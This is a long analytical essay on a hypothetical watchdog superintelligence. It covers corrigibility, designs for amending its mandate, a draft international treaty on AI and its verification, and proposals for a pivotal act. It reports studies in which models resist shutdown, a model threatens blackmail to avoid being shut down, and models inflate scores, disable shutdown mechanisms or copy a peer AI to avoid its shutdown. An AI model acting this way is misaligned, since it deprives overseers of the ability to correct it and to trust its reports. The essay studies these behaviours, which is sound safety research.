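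Thorstad replies that people can ask an AI to stop, and that the request itself matters. His dog wants to eat something disgusting on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that cares about people's wishes may want to carry on until they object, but it should treat an urgent objection as a sign that carrying on could be disastrous.

Most AI systems have good reason to treat an order to stop as evidence that they have made a mistake. That reason is weaker for a watchdog AI that resists capture. The order might come from worried officials or from a rival who has taken those officials' families hostage, so the system has to doubt it.

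Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. They show that, in an unfamiliar situation, each goal that favours shutdown can be matched with many that favour staying on, and conclude that the AI will probably resist shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because current models apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. This objection seems right, but it offers little reassurance here, because a watchdog AI trained to resist unauthorised shutdown could apply that training to new cases too and resist authorised shutdown.

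Some researchers try to remove an AI's interest in staying on. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents that collect coins in small grid worlds to be neutral between longer and shorter runs. The agents scored nearly as high as possible on the researchers' own measures. But Thorstad points out that such an agent chooses at random whether to extend its run, even if a longer run would let it collect far more coins. A watchdog AI trained this way might choose at random whether to repair its own power supply.

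Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, considers an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If it worked out how to escape human control, it would switch itself off and harm nobody, so its shutdown would warn people that it had become dangerous. Such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, though Goldstein thinks this problem is not so serious. It could be useful for testing dangerous capabilities, but it would be bad at blocking other AI development because if anyone tried to switch it off, it would want them to succeed.

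### Experiments on models that resist shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

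Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told to prioritize shutdown over everything else. *The Law of Stop* notes that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, where an operator puts standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is worrying because a watchdog AI's builders would probably put its shutdown rules among its standing instructions.

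Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs under each set of instructions. The experiment used a stricter measure of compliance, under which the model had to immediately make the request that would shut it down.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
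| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The same clear instructions also stopped o3 and o4-mini from resisting. The DeepMind researchers conclude that the models were mostly confused about which instruction mattered more, and that the experiment provides little evidence of a drive to survive. They don't rule out a mild preference for survival, or claim that their wording would work everywhere. The clarified instructions from Schlatter's team worked less well when the DeepMind researchers tried them in their own setup.

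In the comments, a critic replied that a model avoiding shutdown to finish its task is what the theory predicts, and that the worry was never about a survival drive. The critic added that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with a task. One of the researchers answered that avoiding shutdown to finish a particular job is different from a general habit of self-preservation, which the experiment doesn't show.

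Gemini always complied after finishing its maths problems, but even a tendency to finish the task first would be dangerous in a watchdog AI, because its task has no end. The results for clear instructions are more encouraging for builders who want a system that always stops when asked. Builders who want it to obey some people and resist others would need a different experiment, with genuine orders, forged orders and orders given under duress.

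Other tests also suggest that emphasising a goal makes resistance more likely. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind traced such behaviour largely to prompts that stressed the goal's importance, and that it almost disappeared without that language. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that gave Gemini models chances to scheme during coding tasks in Google's own research software. The models didn't scheme unprompted, but sometimes did when prompts gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to be goal-directed.

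Companies rarely use prompts like that, which is reassuring about ordinary products. But a watchdog AI would have a mandate stating that humanity's survival depends on its task, which is about as strong an emphasis as anyone could give. Krakovna and colleagues used a real working environment, and their models rarely suspected a test. The shutdown and blackmail experiments use artificial dilemmas that models often suspect are tests, so their rates are weak evidence of how often models would resist in real use.

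An AI could also resist by giving bad advice about its own replacement. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model judges whether to replace a deployed system, sometimes in the role of that system and sometimes as its proposed replacement. A model is probably biased towards its own survival if it invents difficulties in switching when it is the deployed system but dismisses them when it is the replacement. People could run this test before asking a watchdog AI whether it should be retired.

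### Goertzel's duty to be open-minded

Goertzel's essay on the AI Nanny considers the objection that people who notice a mistake in the AI's goals couldn't fix it, because "it won't let you." He calls this a tough problem with no perfect solution. He answers that the AI Nanny would have a duty to listen when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals. He admits that it might also misread this duty, and then interpret its other goals wrongly and closed-mindedly. He thinks people should accept some risk of this if the alternatives are worse.

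This duty helps if the AI has misunderstood a well-written goal, but much less if it has correctly understood a badly written one. Suppose the mandate bans every AI above a certain level, and people later realise that the ban is blocking a safe system that could end a pandemic. The AI Nanny could listen to them, check the wording, correctly conclude that it had understood the mandate, and keep enforcing the ban.

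The system has to decide who counts as intelligent and thoughtful, even when it has misread a goal. It might reason that thoughtful people understand why the ban is necessary, so anyone who objects isn't thoughtful. It could also hear every objection and still reject them all.

The same AI interprets both its main goals and its duty to listen to people, so if it misreads one, it will tend to misread the other. If it has a 10% chance of misreading each, the chance that it misreads both could be close to 10%. That chance would be only 1% if the errors were independent, so an independent safeguard would be valuable.

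A more open-minded AI is also easier to capture, because a rival with a persuasive argument doesn't need a password.

### Making corrigibility the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would make corrigibility an AI's only goal. An AI that wants to cure cancer and also stay correctable has a reason to resist any correction that would delay the cure. Removing the cure as a goal removes that reason. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control them.

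An AI like this could still guard against rivals, but only if its overseers ordered it to. They could withdraw a faulty order at once, which would make it much more likely that problems are fixed in time. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), a restatement of Harms's case, suggests that corrigibility is simple and natural enough to teach with fairly ordinary training methods. It presents the approach as a way to gain time while the risk from AI is acute.

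In an interview with Rob Wiblin in October 2025, Harms called the plan extremely dangerous and said that slowing AI research would be much wiser. Almost nobody had tested the idea by then. The AI would also be amoral by design, so the main protection against its overseers giving it a terrible order would be their own decency.

That is the main argument against it. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* warns that corrigible superintelligence makes misuse and totalitarianism more likely, and that AI is on course to give a small group of company or government leaders dictatorial power. The post's author adds in the comments that power-hungry people will almost certainly win any struggle over such a system. Harms's proposal reduces the risk from a faulty mandate but increases the risk from the people in charge. On the earlier numbers, even a perfect ability to make repairs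 would justify accepting at most a 10% chance of capture.

Another commenter thinks corrigible systems wouldn't last. An AI that acts on its own judgement could outmanoeuvre one that has to check with people first. The corrigible AI's owner might then ask it for advice, and it might recommend replacing itself with a successor that nobody can correct. This is a serious problem if the two systems are evenly matched. A watchdog AI that keeps a long lead over its rivals would have time to wait for approval, though it might lose its chance to act if a rival made a sudden breakthrough.

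### Amendments, panels and mutual checks

Most practical designs would let some people change the system under some conditions. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman suggests that amending or retiring the night watchman should require a consensus of the major powers. Requiring more powers to agree would make the system harder to capture but also harder to repair.

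Suppose five powers hold the keys. Each has an 80% chance of supporting a necessary repair and a 30% chance of joining an attempt to seize the system, and they decide independently. If f is still 10% and somebody notices every fault, the risks are roughly these:

| Powers that must agree | Chance of repair (d) | Chance of capture (c) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can amend the mandate | 0% | 0% | 10% |
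| Three of five | 94% | 16% | 17% |
| Four of five | 74% | 3% | 6% |
| All five | 33% | 0.2% | 7% |

On these numbers, requiring four votes is slightly better than requiring all five, because one stubborn government can't block a repair. It is also much better than requiring a simple majority. But if four of the powers belong to one alliance, they may act as one, and the four-vote rule then offers little protection. If a fault benefits one power, unanimity is worse than it appears in the table, because that power will probably veto the repair.

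The rule also has to keep working if the countries that write it lose their importance. Neyman doesn't want it to name the United States and China, because they may not be important in a hundred years. An old treaty that still gave the Vatican great power would look odd today. But if the rule refers only to "major powers", somebody has to decide which countries qualify. If the AI decides, it can influence who may amend its mandate.

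*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that an agent which accepts amendments can gain an incentive to manipulate people into removing the barriers that keep it from a higher score. A watchdog AI hindered by privacy laws could obey them while persuading each government to vote for an exemption.

Neyman would leave unclear cases to a panel that interprets the mandate, much as courts interpret statutes. The panel could consist of people, AIs or people with AI assistance. It could decide whether the ban covers a new kind of chip, but it couldn't rewrite the ban, so taking over the panel would give someone less power than taking over the full controls. The panel also couldn't openly repair a rule that was clear but wrong. Neyman also considers having the night watchman simulate a panel and do what its members would agree on. Nobody could bribe the simulated members, but the night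 watchman might misjudge what real members would say, and the people affected would have no one to appeal to.

A fixed end date, such as Goertzel's 200 years, limits how long a fault can last without giving anyone the power to correct the system or switch it off. It works only if people survive until then. If a fault has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of one is 87% over 200 years and 18% over 20 years. A short term is therefore a useful substitute for an amendment rule, but a very long one is hardly better than no end date.

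Builders could also divide the work among several systems. Neyman suggests that one system might choose an action, a second check that the mandate allows it, and a third carry it out. If the United States and China couldn't agree on one night watchman, each could build its own, and the two could oversee each other. He leaves open what would happen if China's system tried to stop the American one from defending Taiwan.

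AI systems that check one another have to be willing to report one another, and some evidence now suggests that they may not be. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) asked models to evaluate another AI, or to manage the files that contained it, when doing the job properly would lead to that AI's shutdown. All of the models sometimes protected the other AI without being told to, by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying it to another server. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the other AI was one it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its *own* shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of another AI, compared with 1% when it didn't.

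*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. The four models also tested with human colleagues protected them from being fired about as much as they protected AIs from shutdown. So the behaviour may be closer to a reluctance to harm a colleague, and doesn't seem to be loyalty among AIs.

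That reluctance would still weaken a system of mutual checks. The models were most protective of partners they trusted, so builders could reduce the problem by keeping the AIs from learning about their past work together. This probably wouldn't remove it, since the models sometimes protected AIs that had been uncooperative.

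## Finding and stopping dangerous projects, with and without a superintelligence

Handing enforcement to a machine creates the risk that its mandate is faulty or that someone captures its controls. People could avoid many of these dangers by doing the enforcement themselves, if they can find the dangerous projects, tell them apart from harmless ones, and stop them in time. A draft treaty already sets out a detailed plan for doing this without a superintelligence.

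### A treaty that people enforce

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft agreement from MIRI. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing AI.

The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so most of the limits apply to computing power, which inspectors can count. The draft measures training in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations, and hardware in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

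| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, and approved techniques only |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

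The limit on chips backs up the limit on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week at full speed to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24.

These limits are low. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses, which they set low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce something dangerous.

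States would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, move it to a declared facility and submit a register. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is unavoidable here because better algorithms would let developers make progress without more chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so states could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The treaty's technical body could exempt medical technology and self-driving cars, even from the 10^24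 limit, so hospitals with a slightly too capable drug-design program could apply for an exemption.

Enforcement begins with controls on exporting chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. Members first use diplomacy and economic sanctions against anyone found to be working towards a superintelligence. If those fail, they may escalate to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The wording seems broad enough to cover sabotage or military force, though members also commit to a dispute process meant to keep such actions rare.

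The two founding powers would have to agree on every major decision, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. This makes the treaty hard to capture but also hard to repair, as the unanimity rule does for a watchdog AI. The only shortcut is that the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both powers approved it.

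### What inspectors could detect

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey ways one country could check another's compliance. They assume the cheater is a state with plenty of money and expertise.

| Mechanism | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and security cameras | Declared chips exist and stay where they are | Needs physical access to data centres |
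| Location signals from the chips | Roughly where each chip is | Somebody who breaks the chip's security can fake the location |
| Compute accounting | Declared work leaves too few chip-hours for a banned training run | To re-run samples of the work, both sides need a data centre they trust |
| Outside measurements such as power use | Whether chips are probably training a model or just running one | Unreliable against a state that is trying to hide |
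| Limits on data links between groups of chips | The chips can answer users but can't efficiently join a large training run | Inspectors must keep watching the hardware |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Whether the chip is doing the work its owner declared | Needs tamper-proofing, and perhaps two years of development |
| Secure environments for testing models | The model under test is the one its owner really uses | Existing chips may not withstand a determined state, and the tests themselves are immature |
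| Interviews and whistleblowers | Many kinds of violation, including banned research | Somebody who knows has to be willing to talk |

Most of these mechanisms weren't ready when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and needed years of research. They were optimistic because of the first row. Inspectors who can enter a data centre and count the chips don't need reporting mechanisms built into the chips. So states could probably verify many agreements soon, if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in.

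Apart from interviews and whistleblowers, every method in the table works only on chips that inspectors already know about. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, which can be hard to detect. The narrow supply chain makes chips easier to track. A search for giant buildings could miss a project, because several small sites can increasingly train one model together.

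Tracking new chips doesn't account for those already sold. Some people expect these to hardly matter within a few years, because new chips will far outnumber them. Scher and colleagues argue that they will still matter, since the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not on their share of the total. This seems right, because a hidden cluster big enough to train a superintelligence doesn't become safer when somebody builds a hundred monitored ones. The draft therefore relies on police and intelligence agencies to find existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption and informers.

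### Narrow AI as the monitor

Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who study global catastrophic risks, have proposed a middle option in which narrow AI does the global monitoring. For example, a program that looks for chips that went missing after leaving a factory needs little general ability and no goals of its own, so it wouldn't resist being switched off or try to get around its instructions.

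Narrow AI could also make inspections easier to accept. Governments and companies fear that foreign inspectors will steal their secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe an AI, trusted by both sides, that could examine a model and reveal only whether it complies. Getting two rivals to trust the same AI would be difficult. They might trust a program small enough for both to read in full, but such a program may not be able to judge a frontier model.

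Narrow AI mostly replaces labour. It can't look inside a building that a government has closed to inspectors, and it doesn't make anyone obey. It would also make mass surveillance cheap. Tracking chips intrudes mainly on companies, but reading researchers' messages to learn their intentions intrudes on people, and whoever runs such a system could easily use it against journalists or the opposition. With a narrow monitor, the danger comes from the operators' goals rather than the machine's. This danger is familiar, and governments have some practice in limiting it, though their record is imperfect.

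### What a superintelligence might add

A superintelligence might find hidden projects that inspectors and narrow programs miss by combining thousands of weak clues, such as unusual hiring, a purchase of cooling equipment and a physicist who has stopped publishing. How much this would help is uncertain, because even a superintelligence can't recover evidence that nobody collected. If it has only the treaty's sensors, it may soon reach the limit of what they can reveal. It could gather more by breaking into computers around the world, but any additional finds would be due as much to the intrusion as to its intelligence, and the states it spied on would treat it as an enemy.

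A limited superintelligence might also judge intent. The draft treaty avoids the question by treating any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build a superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. This rule is crude but leaves little room for dispute. If the superintelligence judged intent and capability well, it could allow a huge training run for weather forecasting and stop a small one designed to produce a hacking AI.

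Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they settled for limiting computing power because nobody can currently predict a model's abilities with confidence before training it. A superintelligence might be able to, but its overseers couldn't check its predictions about the projects it stopped, because they would never learn what the finished models would have done.

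### Keeping pace with better algorithms

A superintelligence would be hardest to replace if dangerous training no longer needed many specialised chips. This would eventually happen under a fixed compute limit. If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a run that takes C operations today will take C/g^t operations in t years, so the models that can be trained within the limit will keep getting better.

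Estimates of g vary considerably. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates, which imply halving times of 6 and 7½ months. The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests much faster progress in matching a capability that somebody else has already reached. One participant in the discussion finds it plausible that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 16 to 26 each year, but thinks this overstates the underlying progress.

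The table shows how long the draft's lower threshold would last at different rates. The last column is based on the purely illustrative assumption that the smallest dangerous training run would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Until 10^22 FLOP achieves what 10^24 does today | Until 10^22 FLOP achieves what 10^27 does today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | Slow end of Ho and colleagues' range | 7.8 years | 19 years |
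| 2.8 times | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 4.4 years | 11 years |
| 4 times | A 2025 guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei | 3.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 16 times | Low end of the disputed catch-up range | 1.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 60 times | The highest catch-up estimate | 1.1 years | 2.8 years |

The evidence for the catch-up rows is shaky, but they still matter for enforcement because a violator doesn't have to invent anything, only reproduce a leading laboratory's work at much lower cost.

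The treaty's technical body could keep lowering the thresholds, but it would then have to monitor smaller machines. At the threefold yearly rate of progress that Scher and colleagues use, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection. They warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try, so they want to restrict research as well as chips.

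Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI progress may not be steady. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and the model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

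Loss falls both when efficiency improves and when developers use more computing power, which a treaty would prevent. The trend alone doesn't separate these causes, so it doesn't show that efficiency is now improving seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied the research it had saved up and caught up on scale all at once.

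That explanation of the timing seems plausible to me, but it doesn't make a treaty body's job much easier. Research that builds up for two years and arrives in one spring is harder to regulate than a smooth trend, because thresholds that look safe can suddenly stop being safe. Scher and colleagues give an older example. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

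Developers could instead limit something closer to capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Each company would stop at a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go on. Efficiency gains don't weaken such a limit, because a more efficient project reaches it sooner.

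But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. The draft treaty at least counts reinforcement learning towards its limits. Loss also can't help catch a secret project, because the project won't publish it.

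Some evidence suggests that a cap on computing power would itself slow efficiency gains. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which one technique saves about 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run four times as efficient at 10^25. Under a cap of 10^24, cheats would get less from such techniques, and the table above would be too pessimistic. Forethought also takes the pattern as moderate evidence that restricting research without restricting computing power wouldn't work.

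Better data is a harder problem. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, so the balance may differ at the frontier. If the balance is similar there, a treaty has to control not only ideas but also data sets, which people can copy without moving any chips.

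The draft may already need revising for another reason. Scher and colleagues warned that limits on training would not be enough once existing models could do much of the work of AI research, because people could use those models to find more efficient algorithms. AI systems now help develop their successors, so a treaty signed today would probably have to restrict how people use the best existing models. That would be more intrusive than anything in the table of limits.

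### The arithmetic of false alarms

Every enforcer, human or artificial, will sometimes accuse the innocent. Suppose a monitor watches a million computing workloads, ten of which are dangerous, and it catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would raise about ten true alarms and a thousand false ones, so about 1% of its alarms would be real.

| Monitoring | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
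|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Two independent checks must agree | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Two checks must agree, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| One check on 100 million workloads, ten of them dangerous | 10 | 100,000 | 0.01% |

A thousand false alarms are a nuisance if the enforcer responds to each with a phone call. A thousand inspections would be a heavy burden, since international nuclear inspectors monitor a little over 700 declared facilities worldwide. If the enforcer automatically destroys the data centre after each alarm, it destroys about a hundred innocent ones for every dangerous one, and some of the innocent ones will belong to hospitals or to states with nuclear weapons.

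Requiring a second check to agree greatly reduces false alarms if the two checks are independent. But unusual workloads tend to look unusual to everybody, so the checks may share many of their mistakes. Requiring agreement also lets more dangerous projects through. The chance of missing at least one of the ten dangerous projects is about 10% with one check and about 18% if both must agree.

The last row shows how falling thresholds make this problem worse. As training becomes more efficient, the enforcer has to watch many more computers, nearly all of them harmless, so false alarms increase even if the monitor is as accurate as before.

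A superintelligence might be far more accurate. For half of its alarms to be correct in the original example, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless workload in 100,000. To be 95% confident of that, its builders would need to test it on about 300,000 harmless workloads with no false alarms, which they could perhaps do. Measuring how many dangerous projects it catches is much harder, because there are hardly any real examples, and the people running future projects will be trying to make them look harmless.

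An enforcer that estimates risks accurately still has to decide how likely danger must be before it uses force. If it weighs the expected harms, it will act on a 1% chance whenever missing a dangerous project would be more than about a hundred times as bad as attacking a harmless one. If the missed project could cause human extinction and a mistaken attack would destroy one data centre, it will attack every time. An AI enforcer with perfectly good values and a correct estimate of the odds could therefore still destroy a thousand innocent businesses.

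Its mandate would therefore need a rule that doesn't depend on this comparison, such as allowing only reversible measures until someone has confirmed the alarm. Most owners can tolerate having a workload suspended for a day, provided that hospitals and power grids are exempt or have a backup. However, a project that really is dangerous might finish, or copy itself elsewhere, during the delay. Neyman's night watchman already runs some of this risk with invasions, because it issues a warning before it destroys any weapons. The risk is greater under a treaty because people are slower, but a slow response also gives the accused time to explain.

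### Bans and frameworks in late 2026

No government has adopted anything like the draft treaty. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill in September. The bill would ban superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill has not become law.

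*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines a superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one that could disempower humanity. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The definition is much wider than the one in the draft treaty, and lawyers could argue for years about which existing models it covers. But both texts would forbid a watchdog AI, because neither exempts a superintelligence meant to stop the others.

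Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues made estimates in 2025 that support part of that objection. They thought a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries, without global enforcement, might gain a couple of years. The bill addresses the objection by making an international ban a goal of US policy.

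President Donald Trump, by contrast, told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated an objection to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. The same month, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House that leaves them largely to police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

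Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this means agreeing on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Shared verification methods would help prepare for a treaty, but they fall far short of a ban or a worldwide register of chips.

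The Barbados summit also showed that many countries want computing power in return. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of it. This needn't conflict with enforcement, since inspectors could watch a few shared pools more easily than hundreds of private clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining.

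The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

### Whether a treaty could hold, and for how long

People who think no treaty would hold can point to nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired the bomb, as did North Korea after signing. Four exceptions in half a century is a good record for a nuclear treaty, but it would be disastrous for a treaty on superintelligence, where Scher and colleagues believe a single exception could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

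The draft treaty could also collapse. Its drafters foresee leaders who suspect a secret project elsewhere and have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build a superintelligence first. A state that left could move quickly because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might force such a state to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but it would also deprive everyone of the AI they already use, and Scher and colleagues judged that loss too great.

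These objections are serious, but most of them also apply to a watchdog AI. It too has to succeed every time. Governments that won't let foreign inspectors count their chips are unlikely to let a foreign superintelligence watch everything they do. Somebody could get around their refusal only by building the watchdog without their consent, and governments would then fear the watchdog project itself, in the same way that fear of secret projects would strain the treaty.

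The opposite view is that a working treaty makes a watchdog AI unnecessary. This is persuasive as long as training a dangerous model takes thousands of specialised chips from a handful of factories. Inspectors can then do most of the monitoring with help from narrow programs, and nobody has to trust a superintelligence before knowing how to align one. Even a treaty that eventually failed would give researchers more time.

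The case for relying on a treaty instead of a watchdog AI is much weaker if efficiency keeps improving until a few ordinary computers are enough for a dangerous project. To enforce the treaty, governments would then have to monitor private homes or suppress ideas everywhere. A watchdog AI would have to do the same, though it would be more effective. How soon that happens depends partly on whether governments restrict research while progress still requires a large laboratory. If they wait until dangerous projects need far fewer chips, inspectors will have less to count, and governments will have a stronger reason to build the watchdog AI that the treaty was supposed to make unnecessary.

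## Choosing who builds it: one developer or many institutions

Inspectors may one day lose track of dangerous projects, for example if a few ordinary computers become enough to train a superintelligence. A company, a government, or several rivals working together may then decide to build a watchdog AI. Who builds it matters long before it exists, because everyone it would stop has a reason to react as soon as they hear of the plan.

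### The argument for acting alone

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had heard dozens of people argue that the first developer of a safe AGI should shut down all the others. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he sets out their argument in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
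3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the hardware of all the other groups.

At least a dozen of the people he met meant this seriously. When he pressed them, they said that developers had a moral duty to use force because otherwise nobody would stop the other projects.

Critch accepts the first two steps, but would rather say that "the world" allows other projects to continue. He mainly objects that the third step is based on the assumption that the developer must stop the dangerous projects, when the second shows only that somebody must. A company could instead show influential outsiders what its systems can do and help them to regulate the technology. Critch thinks it could start well before it had AGI, because it would probably first develop other capabilities that those outsiders had thought impossible.

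Critch is right that the third step doesn't follow as stated, but it does if we add the premise that nobody else would act in time, which his critics believe. They pointed out that governments hadn't banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous, despite many proposals and frightening results, and even though such experiments earn far less money than AI does. A year later, one critic conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping AI development. By late 2026, companies had demonstrated many surprising AI capabilities and two members of the US Congress had proposed a ban on superintelligence, but it hadn't become law. So outsiders do respond to evidence, as Critch expected, but it is unclear whether they respond fast enough.

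### Harm before anybody acts

Critch also argues that a plan to shut down other developers does harm even if nobody carries it out. Such a plan could be nonviolent, relying on hacking, threats, or an AI-generated media campaign to get competitors closed by law.

A company with such a plan has to hire people who will accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects these people to find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, and those institutions to become less willing to help. As the company grows, its staff will know one another less well and may start to distrust new colleagues with conventional opinions, who might turn against the plan. If the company builds a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them or defend themselves. They could then make a rash decision when a mistake would do the most damage.

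Competitors will hear about the plan, if only from employees who change jobs. They will have more reason to hurry, because the winner could take away their influence over the future. They may also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their computers could go wrong and injure them. In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the company's own chief executive should be nervous, because an employee willing to break into other companies for the greater good might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the employer.

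These predictions are plausible but mostly untested. Critch was relieved that no successful AI company seemed to hold this philosophy in 2022, but this also meant he couldn't observe its effects at a leading company.

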